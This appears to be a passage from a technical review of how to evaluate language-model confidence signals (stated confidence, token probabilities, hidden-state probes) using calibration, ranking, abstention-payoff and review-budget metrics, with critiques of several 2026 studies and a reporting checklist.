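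Temperature scaling has a less obvious exception in multiple-choice questions. There, the model gives each option a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_j$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

Adjusting $T$ can change which of two questions has the higher confidence in its top option, even though it never changes which option is most probable within a question.

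| Logits of the four options | Top probability at $T=1$ | Top probability at $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 2, 1.2, −8, −8 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

At a temperature of 1, the model is slightly more confident on the first question. At 4, it is clearly more confident on the second, because the higher temperature spreads probability over three plausible rivals on the first question and only one on the second. This reversal can't happen with only two options, since the top probability depends only on the gap between their logits.

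Temperature scaling preserves AUROC for a probe with a single output. It can change AUROC for token probabilities over several options, so researchers should recompute AUROC after scaling them.

### Three rankings by ECE from the same answers

The choice of which signals to recalibrate can determine the result. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested four models on factual questions from SimpleQA that they had converted to a four-option format. They used 1,000 questions for fitting and another 1,000 for testing. For token-probability confidence, they took the probability of the chosen option and scaled it with a softmax temperature. For expressed confidence, they showed the model its own answer in a separate step and asked for one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt gave each label a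 range 0.1 wide, and they used the midpoint as the label's value.

| Model | ECE, stated, raw | ECE, stated, isotonic | ECE, token, raw | ECE, token, scaled | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
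| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

Stated confidence has the lower ECE in three of the four models when both signals are raw, and in all four when both are recalibrated. If only the token probabilities are scaled, they have the lower ECE in all four. Token probability has the higher AUROC throughout, by about 0.10 to 0.20.

A low ECE after recalibration does not show that stated confidence is the better signal. GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.546 means the labels barely separate right answers from wrong ones, so the isotonic map probably sends most of them close to the base rate of 0.637. Reporting a constant would do about as well. If a researcher estimated the base rate on 1,000 questions and reported it for every answer on another 1,000, the expected ECE would be about 0.017. The observed ECE of 0.001 is even lower, so it is partly due to luck.

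The token signal's ECE of 0.037 may not indicate miscalibration either, because a perfectly calibrated signal spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about that size on 1,000 answers. For GPT-4o and Gemma, the difference between the recalibrated signals could therefore reflect how many bins each one occupies. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the scaled token probabilities do seem miscalibrated.

Stated confidence was also recalibrated more flexibly than the token probabilities, because isotonic regression could set a separate value for each of the ten labels, while the token probabilities had only one temperature per model. Kumaran and colleagues chose that temperature to minimise ECE on the fitting questions, and it ranged from 4.1 for GPT-4o to 29.3 for DeepSeek. Isotonic regression on both signals would have made the comparison fairer, and a Brier score for each would have shown how much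 information the low ECE of stated confidence leaves out.

The AUROC figures also need some caution. Kumaran and colleagues did not recompute the AUROC of stated confidence after isotonic regression, reasoning that the map preserves order, but merged labels could have changed it slightly. They also give a single AUROC for raw and scaled token probabilities. The rank correlation with stated confidence ranges from 0.17 to 0.47 for the raw probabilities and from 0.23 to 0.51 for the scaled ones. These correlations would be identical if scaling had preserved the order, so the raw probabilities probably have a somewhat different AUROC.

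A larger discrepancy is that the main text gives an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's scaled token probabilities, while the table gives 0.746. With 1,000 questions, chance can't explain this gap. The higher figure may come from scoring all four options of every question, including the obviously wrong ones, rather than only the option the model chose. The table is the better basis for comparing the two signals because it scores both on the same test questions, and it still shows that stated confidence is clearly worse at ranking answers.

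The study's only result relevant to latent confidence comes from a probe trained to predict correctness from Gemma's hidden states just before it answers. The probe's best AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.533 for stated confidence and 0.631 for token probability. On these questions, then, the probe did no better than the token probabilities that the model already provides.

### Probe studies with an advantage on both metrics

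Other studies found that probes outperformed stated confidence on both ECE and AUROC. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested five open-weight models on factual, mathematical and logical questions. Linear probes read the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asked for confidence, either before or after the model had answered. The table shows how much the probes outperformed the confidence the models stated at the same point.

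| Questions | Reduction in ECE, before | Gain in AUROC, before | Reduction in ECE, after | Gain in AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Mathematical | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Logical | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The gains in AUROC are evidence that the probes contained more usable information about correctness than the stated numbers did. The reductions in ECE are harder to interpret because the comparison uses the raw stated values and its design favours the probes.

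Latent confidence had one advantage because Kale kept the layer with the lowest ECE on validation data. Kale made no comparable choice for stated confidence, such as selecting among several prompts.

The probe's other advantage comes from the sampling. Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%, and kept the same proportions in the training and test sets. A probe can learn this artificial base rate from its training labels, but the model has no access to it. Suppose a model is right on 90% of a benchmark and always states 0.90. Its ECE is 0 on the full benchmark and 0.25 on a sample where it is right on 65% of the questions. This effect alone could produce a gap as large as those in the table, although its size here is unknown. Fitting a Platt map to the stated values on the training questions would have shown how much of the gap remained after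 recalibration.

Another of Kale's experiments shows how much a probe's training target matters. On factual questions, a probe trained on correctness labels, using hidden states from before the answer, had an ECE of 0.161 and an AUROC of 0.696. A second predictor used the same hidden states but was trained to match the scores of a probe with access to the completed answer, and it had an ECE of 0.133 and an AUROC of 0.731. A probe's performance is therefore only an estimate of what the hidden states contain, and a better training method can improve it.

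Sarfati and colleagues also compared raw values when they repeated their forecasting experiment on two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. They trained each probe on 11,835 sampled forecasts and tested it on 2,960.

| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

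A probe on the model's reasoning can benefit if the reasoning already mentions the final answer or a probability. After Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases, the gain in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with a 95% interval from 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 forecasts remained, the gain shrank to 0.055, and the interval included zero. The evidence that the probe has more information is therefore good for GLM-4.5-Air but weak for GLM-4.7-Flash, even though GLM-4.7-Flash has the larger gap in ECE.

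The 8-billion-parameter forecaster is the clearest case of the two signals differing in scale. The probe and stated confidence had almost the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758), but their ECEs were 0.044 and 0.093. The stated values were nearly calibrated below 0.5 and too high above it. Forecasts stated at 0.75 came true 44% of the time, and those stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time. Accuracy rises with stated confidence, so a simple map could correct most of this error. The two signals might then perform about equally well.

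In another experiment, on mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a method that optimises its reasoning and its stated confidence separately. They fitted the probe on problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on 580 attempts at competition problems. After recalibration with isotonic regression, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe. (The paper gives a difference of 0.040 in favour of stated confidence, although these values differ by 0.018.) The probe still had the higher AUROC, at 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, token probability. Without that training, the probe did better than every alternative on both metrics. The probe's usual lead in ECE can therefore disappear when labels are also used to train and recalibrate stated confidence.

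### One map for several datasets

A recalibration map fitted to a mixture of datasets may not be right for any of them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested several confidence signals, including stated confidence and agreement among five sampled answers, on tasks that involve checking AI output, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. They applied both Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Recalibration lowered ECE over the pooled answers, but ECE within individual datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

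A recalibration map fitted to pooled datasets can leave confidence miscalibrated within each dataset. For example, suppose a model states a confidence of 0.80 for every answer in two datasets of equal size, and gets 95% right in one and 65% right in the other. The pooled accuracy is 0.80, so the pooled map changes nothing and the pooled ECE is 0, but confidence is off by 0.15 within each dataset.

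Some of the error that Shi and colleagues found within datasets must be due to chance. The analysis covered 1,936 questions from seven datasets, an average of about 277 per dataset. With that many answers, even a perfectly calibrated signal spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.07. The observed values are about twice as high, so the pooled maps probably left some real error.

Fitting a separate map for each dataset would remove those errors, but it can change the pooled AUROC. In the example, separate maps turn 0.80 into 0.95 for one dataset and 0.65 for the other. The pooled AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.73, although all answers in the same dataset still have the same score. The improvement comes entirely from information about which dataset each answer belongs to. Ghosh and colleagues' separate maps had a similar effect, which is another reason to report AUROC within each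 dataset.

Researchers who use separate maps also need to check whether the deployed system can select the right one for each question. A user's question doesn't come with a dataset label, and its difficulty may differ from anything in the fitting data. On Sarfati and colleagues' forecaster, the well-calibrated probe's ECE rose from 0.044 on the original test set to 0.140 on questions from a different news source, while the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.093 to 0.178. Because a calibration map is based on past accuracy, it needs new labels when the questions change.

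### When the raw stated number is the right one to score

Recalibration helps show how much information a signal carries, but not how far the model's stated number would mislead a user. If the model states 0.93 and the user sees 0.93, it doesn't help the user that a researcher could have mapped it to 0.70. When the stated confidence reaches the user unchanged, the raw ECE and raw Brier score are the relevant results.

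The same is true if another program compares the stated number with a fixed cut-off. In the worked example, 800 answers pass a cut-off of 0.80 on latent confidence, and 230 of them are wrong. After isotonic regression, 500 pass and 50 of them are wrong. Recalibration hasn't improved the ranking, but it makes the cut-off mean what its author probably intended.

A developer can apply a recalibration map before the user sees the model's confidence, but only if the system handles that confidence as a separate value. When a model writes "I'm about 90% sure" in the middle of an explanation, replacing the number is awkward, and the surrounding sentences may still sound too certain. A probe's score doesn't have this problem, because a developer has to build something to display it anyway. Scoring raw stated confidence against a recalibrated probe can therefore be fair when comparing finished products,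 though not when comparing the information in the two signals.

Raw scores are also a reasonable test of whether a model can follow a request for calibrated numbers. The forecasting prompt that Sarfati and colleagues reproduce explains the Brier score to the model and tells it to maximise its reward. Given this prompt, a model that states 0.93 when it is right 70% of the time has failed at the task, and recalibrating its numbers before scoring would hide that failure.

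Verbal labels are a harder case because their raw ECE depends on how the researcher converts them to numbers. Kumaran and colleagues told the model in the prompt that "Highly likely" meant 0.8 to 0.9, so the midpoint is a fair reading of what the model was asked to express. But a user who sees only the words may interpret them differently. Raw ECE measures how well calibrated the labels are for users only if the conversion matches how users interpret them.

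## Matching the metric to abstention and oversight

The choice of metric should depend on how the score will be used. A researcher may want to show that hidden states contain information about errors. A developer may want a system to abstain below a fixed cut-off, or to send its least confident answers to a reviewer. A user or another program may read the score as a probability. Each of these uses calls for a different metric, and in the worked example the metrics don't all rank the same signal highest.

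### Showing that hidden states contain the information

AUROC and resolution both suit this purpose, as long as the researcher computes them on questions not used to train the probe. Neither depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't matter for this claim. In the worked example, latent confidence scores clearly higher on both.

A probe's AUROC applies only to the label it was measured against. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) used arithmetic problems with two to four steps, some of which had a wrong answer inserted at an earlier step. A linear probe trained to tell the corrupted problems from the clean ones reached an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model setups. The paper also tested whether the same probe's score was higher when the corruption led to a wrong final answer. The AUROC for that test was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is no better than chance.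 The probe detects corrupted input, so its high AUROC is no help to an overseer who wants to catch wrong answers.

The second test is weaker evidence than the first. The paper's formula counts an answer as a failure only if the model solved the clean version of the problem, and no setup solved more than 31% of the clean problems. So there were few failures, and many wrong answers counted as non-failures. A probe trained on the final answers might also do better than one trained on corruption.

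### Abstaining at a threshold fixed in advance

For a system that abstains, the natural metric is what its decisions earn. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, giving it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,c,$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, the system should answer whenever its confidence is above 0.5. If the penalty is four times the reward, the threshold rises to 0.8. The table shows the total payoff on the 1,000 answers in the worked example. The recalibrated values come from isotonic regression on the same answers, so they are a best case.

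| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Answer everything | Expressed | Latent, raw | Latent, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 455 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 200 | 240 | 200 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −200 | 0 | 110 | 350 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −1,000 | 0 | −350 | 250 |

Recalibrated latent confidence scores highest in every row. At a penalty of 4, raw latent confidence loses 350 points, because the 300 answers at 0.90 pass the 0.80 threshold and 180 of them are wrong. Expressed confidence never reaches the threshold, so the system abstains on everything and scores 0. AUROC can't show the benefit of recalibration, because it is 0.844 for latent confidence both before and after.

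This metric's weakness is that it requires a value for $c$, the penalty for a mistake, and a result at one value may not hold at another. Raw latent confidence beats expressed confidence at $c = 2$ but loses to it at $c = 1$ and $c = 4$. If nobody can agree on the penalty, it is better to report the payoff for several values than to pick one.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used the same payoffs to test whether models abstain when they should. They stated the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, varied it up to 100, and let the models answer or abstain. The models' abstention rate and stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose. The researchers then applied the threshold $c/(1+c)$ to the stated confidence instead of using the models' own decisions.

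On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the payoff of all ten models. GPT-5-nano, for example, went from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Wang and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the stated values are often useful, but all ten payoffs were still below 0, the score for a system that never answered. The gains are weak evidence that the stated confidence was good enough to act on, because they mostly reflect how many points models lose by answering everything under such penalties.

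### Sending a fixed share of answers to review

A team that can check 200 of every 1,000 answers needs to know how many errors those 200 will contain. The relevant metrics are the number of errors caught within the budget and the precision, which is the share of reviewed answers that are wrong. In the table, an asterisk marks budgets that split a group of tied answers, which are ordered randomly.

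| Share reviewed | Errors caught, random choice | Errors caught, expressed | Errors caught, latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 60* | 85* |
| 20% | 80 | 120 | 170 |
| 50% | 200 | 225* | 350 |

With a budget of 20%, or 200 reviews, reviewers catch 120 of the 400 errors using expressed confidence (60% precision) and 170 using latent confidence (85% precision). Since 200 reviews can find at most 200 errors, papers should also report this maximum so that readers don't judge the 170 against all 400.

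These counts contain the same information as accuracy at coverage, so recalibration affects them only if it changes the order of the scores or creates ties. AUROC is not a safe substitute, because the ROC curves of two signals can cross.

The count assumes that reviewers recognise every error they are shown, but they may miss some. Suppose they recognise 90% of the errors flagged using expressed confidence but only 60% of those flagged using latent confidence, perhaps because the latter look more plausible. They would then correct 108 errors with expressed confidence and 102 with latent confidence, which reverses the comparison. If reviewers are available, the number of errors they actually correct is worth measuring. Precision also matters because false alarms take up reviewers' time, and when errors are rare, even a good signal produces mostly false alarms.

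In a live system, answers usually arrive one at a time, so nobody can sort all 1,000 before choosing the 200 least confident. The system needs a confidence cut-off set from past data instead, and that cut-off may send more or less than 20% of new answers to review.

### Moving a cut-off to new data

A cut-off chosen on one dataset can produce different coverage, different risk or both on another. The simplest cause is a change in difficulty. Suppose the share of correct answers changes, but correct and wrong answers each keep the distribution of latent scores they have in the worked example. The system answers only at the highest latent value, which is the right policy for a penalty of 4, and sends answers at the lowest value to a reviewer.

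| Share correct | Coverage | Risk | Payoff per 1,000 questions | Share sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 63% | 4% | 500 | 13% |
| 0.60 | 50% | 10% | 250 | 20% |
| 0.30 | 31% | 28% | −125 | 31% |

AUROC is 0.844 in every row, but on the hardest questions the abstention rule loses points and the review queue is more than 50% longer than the team planned. A good AUROC on new data therefore does not guarantee that an old cut-off still works.

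The scores can also shift. *CHASE* (2026), a study of selective prediction on ambiguous inputs, set a threshold to keep 80% of cases under one set of conditions and found that it kept a different share under another. A threshold depends on the scale and spread of the scores in the data used to choose it, and either can change. The study therefore compares its methods at a true coverage of 80% by finding a new threshold for each set of conditions. This is fair for comparing rankings, but a deployed system doesn't get a new threshold whenever its inputs change, so the risk at the original threshold needs to be reported too.

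Coverage can change while risk stays almost the same. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave a model either 18 or 6 frames of each video. A threshold chosen with 18 frames kept 63.7% of the answers at a risk of 9.4%. With 6 frames, the same threshold kept 53.7% at a risk of 9.3%. This is a good result for abstention, since the system answers less often when it has less evidence. But if the rejected answers go to reviewers, they have to check 46% of all questions instead of 36%.

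*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) shows how much the rule for choosing the cut-off can matter. It applied two rules to identical risk scores on shifted data. With a risk limit of 5%, a cut-off fitted on pooled data kept 50.1% of the answers but broke the limit in 6 of 27 tests. A cut-off from the original data never broke the limit but kept only 1.4% of the answers. Because the scores were identical, the area under the risk-coverage curve was the same for both rules and would not reveal either result.

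### A metric with the threshold held fixed

In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) used a metric that reflects how well a cut-off chosen on pooled data works on each benchmark. They tested confidence signals on 12 open-weight models that answer questions about images. The metric is the percentage of correct decisions about which answers to flag, where a decision is correct if it flags a wrong answer or leaves a right one alone. For each model and signal, they pooled at most 60 questions from each benchmark and chose the cut-off that made the most correct decisions on them. They then applied that cut-off unchanged to each full benchmark.

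This metric is closely related to the payoff at $c = 1$. The number of correct decisions is the number of wrong answers flagged plus the number of right answers accepted. Since the wrong answers flagged are all the wrong answers minus those accepted, the metric equals

$$\frac{\text{all wrong answers} + \text{payoff at } c=1}{n}.$$

In the worked example, this metric is (400 + 240)/1,000, or 64%, for expressed confidence with a cut-off of 0.5. It gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, which is wrong for many uses. It also depends on the base rate, so it needs to be compared with the results of flagging nothing or everything.

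The table shows this comparison for two multiple-choice benchmarks. The models were right on 84.9% of the ScienceQA questions and 45.8% of the MMMU questions. Token entropy here is the highest entropy at any token of the answer, measured in an extra run at a higher sampling temperature.

| Benchmark | Signal | AUROC | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Flag nothing | 0.50 | 84.9% |
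| ScienceQA | Stated confidence | 0.58 | 80.7% |
| ScienceQA | P(True) | 0.77 | 64.3% |
| ScienceQA | Token entropy | 0.79 | 85.7% |
| MMMU | Flag everything | 0.50 | 54.2% |
| MMMU | P(True) | 0.68 | 66.6% |
| MMMU | Token entropy | 0.72 | 56.1% |

On ScienceQA, P(True) ranks answers much better than stated confidence does, but its fixed cut-off leads to far more mistakes. It gives about 21 fewer correct decisions per 100 answers than flagging nothing would, so it must flag about 21 more right answers than wrong ones. A cut-off chosen for ScienceQA alone would avoid this problem. On MMMU, P(True) does better with its fixed cut-off than token entropy does, although token entropy still has the better AUROC. On ScienceQA, even token entropy does less than one point better than never flagging an answer.

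Seifi and colleagues did not test trained probes, and the evidence on how probes perform on new data mostly concerns their ranking. When Goel and colleagues trained their probe on four types of corruption and tested it on a fifth, AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every type and model, but this was a mild shift because the problems came from the same templates. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' hidden-state estimator had an AUROC of only 0.659 on entirely new datasets, and the ECE of Sarfati and colleagues' probe roughly tripled on questions from a new source. None of these figures shows how coverage or risk changes when a cut-off chosen on old data is applied to new data, so a developer who reuses a cut-off has to test it on labelled answers from the new source.

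### Reading the number as a probability

If a person or program takes a confidence score of 0.80 to mean an 80% chance of being right, the comparison should use both ECE and the Brier score. ECE gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy in units a reader can understand, and the Brier score also rewards confidence scores that separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

There is also a reason to prefer the Brier score when different readers will act at different thresholds. Take a reader who accepts answers with a confidence above $t$. Count a loss of $t$ for every wrong answer they accept and $1-t$ for every correct answer they reject. (With $t = c/(1+c)$, this is the shortfall from a perfect payoff, divided by $1+c$.) Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the loss from a wrong answer with confidence $p$ is

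$$\int_0^p t\,dt = \frac{p^2}{2},$$

and the loss from a correct answer with confidence $p$ is

$$\int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2}.$$

The Brier score is twice the average loss of readers whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because each answer's average loss across those readers is half its squared error.

This explains why expressed confidence has the better raw Brier score in the worked example. Raw latent confidence has a higher payoff only at thresholds between 0.60 and about 0.71, and expressed confidence does at least as well at all others. But the Brier score can mislead when all readers act at the same threshold. If that threshold is 0.67, raw latent confidence is better for them, and the payoff there is the metric to use.

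Results from Seifi and colleagues illustrate why ECE is not enough. Before recalibration, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.29 and P(True) had an ECE of 0.25. After recalibration with one map per model and signal, every signal had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13, about the same as always reporting the average error rate. The signals still differed in Brier score, which ranked them in the same order as AUROC. Some remaining ECE is expected, because each map had to cover benchmarks of very different difficulty.

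### Scores the model acts on

In all four uses, someone outside the model reads the score. None of the metrics so far measures whether the model's own behaviour depends on the same information. A reviewer can use a probe that has no influence on the model, and a signal that predicts errors poorly may still predict the model's behaviour well.

Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict abstention even though it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. They had four models answer 1,000 questions, then presented the questions again with an option to abstain. For all four models, adding stated confidence from the first round to a regression that already included token probability and controls such as question difficulty improved the prediction of abstention. Adding token probability to a regression that already included stated confidence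 also improved it, so each signal contained information about abstention that the other lacked. For Gemma 3 27B, stated confidence was the better predictor of the two.

The researchers also tested whether their correctness probe on Gemma's hidden states could predict abstention. The part of the probe's output that the two confidence signals didn't already explain didn't help predict it. They therefore found no sign that Gemma used any other information the probe had found about correctness when deciding whether to answer.

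These are correlations, but an intervention on Gemma gives stronger evidence. Kumaran and colleagues computed the average difference in hidden states between questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and questions where it barely did. Adding this difference to the model's hidden states cut abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 53.7% to 59.2%. The model's internal confidence therefore strongly affects how often it answers, but only modestly affects how well it chooses which questions to answer.

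The payoff can also evaluate the model's own policy. Without the option to abstain, GPT-4o got 637 of the 1,000 questions right. With it, GPT-4o got 300 right and 134 wrong and abstained on the rest. Under the payoff formula, abstaining was worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the reward for a correct one. Above about 2.2 times, never answering would have been better still. These results show that a confidence signal can influence abstention without producing a good policy. They don't show that GPT-4o failed to follow instructions, because the prompt didn't state any penalties.

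Kumaran later measured the difference between the two roles directly, by subtracting a signal's AUROC for correctness from its AUROC for the later decision to abstain. The difference was between 0.05 and 0.26 for confidence stated as a verbal label, in eight combinations of model and dataset, and mostly near zero for token probability. A model that abstains whenever its stated confidence is low would produce a positive difference even if that confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence shared with token probability. The remainder still predicted abstention but predicted correctness at close to chance, which makes this explanation less likely.

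In the opposite case, a probe detects errors that the model makes anyway. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a written solution to a mathematics problem would reach the right answer. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.674 for stated confidence. The model's average stated confidence was 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. The probes for the other four models with a held-out test did worse, with AUROCs between 0.724 and 0.852. Another table gives an AUROC of only 0.800 for Qwen2.5-3B on 89 problems.

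Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the probe to improve the model's accuracy. Subtracting the probe's direction from the hidden states changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Asking the model to revise its answers didn't help, and would have gained only one point even with a perfect error detector. Blending in hidden states from a correct solution reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero at one setting. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal.

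The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. In a fourth experiment, the probe picked the most promising of 12 solutions to each problem. The smaller model's accuracy was 62% with the probe and 75% with a majority vote, although 88% of the problems had at least one correct solution. But choosing among finished solutions changes nothing inside the model, so this result doesn't test causation. The probe is probably better at recognising hard problems than at comparing solutions to the same problem, a weakness that AUROC within each question would reveal. The samples were also small. In one condition, subtracting the probe's direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but the published values are consistent with a sample of only 15 problems, so the gain would be just two correct answers.

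Goel and colleagues found a similar gap between detection and behaviour. One of their interventions had the model redo the corrupted step when their probe raised an alarm. This reduced the share of problems that set off the alarm from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy didn't improve by a similar amount. Most of the wrong answers must therefore have had other causes. As with the first study, the result limits what a developer can achieve by intervening on the signal, but the signal could still be useful for deciding which problems a person should look at.

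### What a comparison should report

- The intended use, with the cost of a wrong answer or the review budget, fixed before anyone looks at the results.
- The number of answers and the number of errors in each dataset, and how many answers were dropped because the stated confidence was unreadable.
- The prompt and the moment at which each signal was measured, and the label that the probe was trained to predict.
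- AUROC on held-out questions, overall and within each dataset, with ties counting half and a text-only classifier for comparison.
- ECE and the Brier score for both signals, raw and after the same recalibration, next to the scores of a constant report of the base rate.
- The payoff at the chosen threshold next to the payoffs for answering everything and for answering nothing, or the errors caught and the precision at the chosen budget.
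- The coverage and risk of the unchanged cut-off on at least one dataset that played no part in choosing it.
- A paired interval for the difference between the signals on the metric that matches the use.
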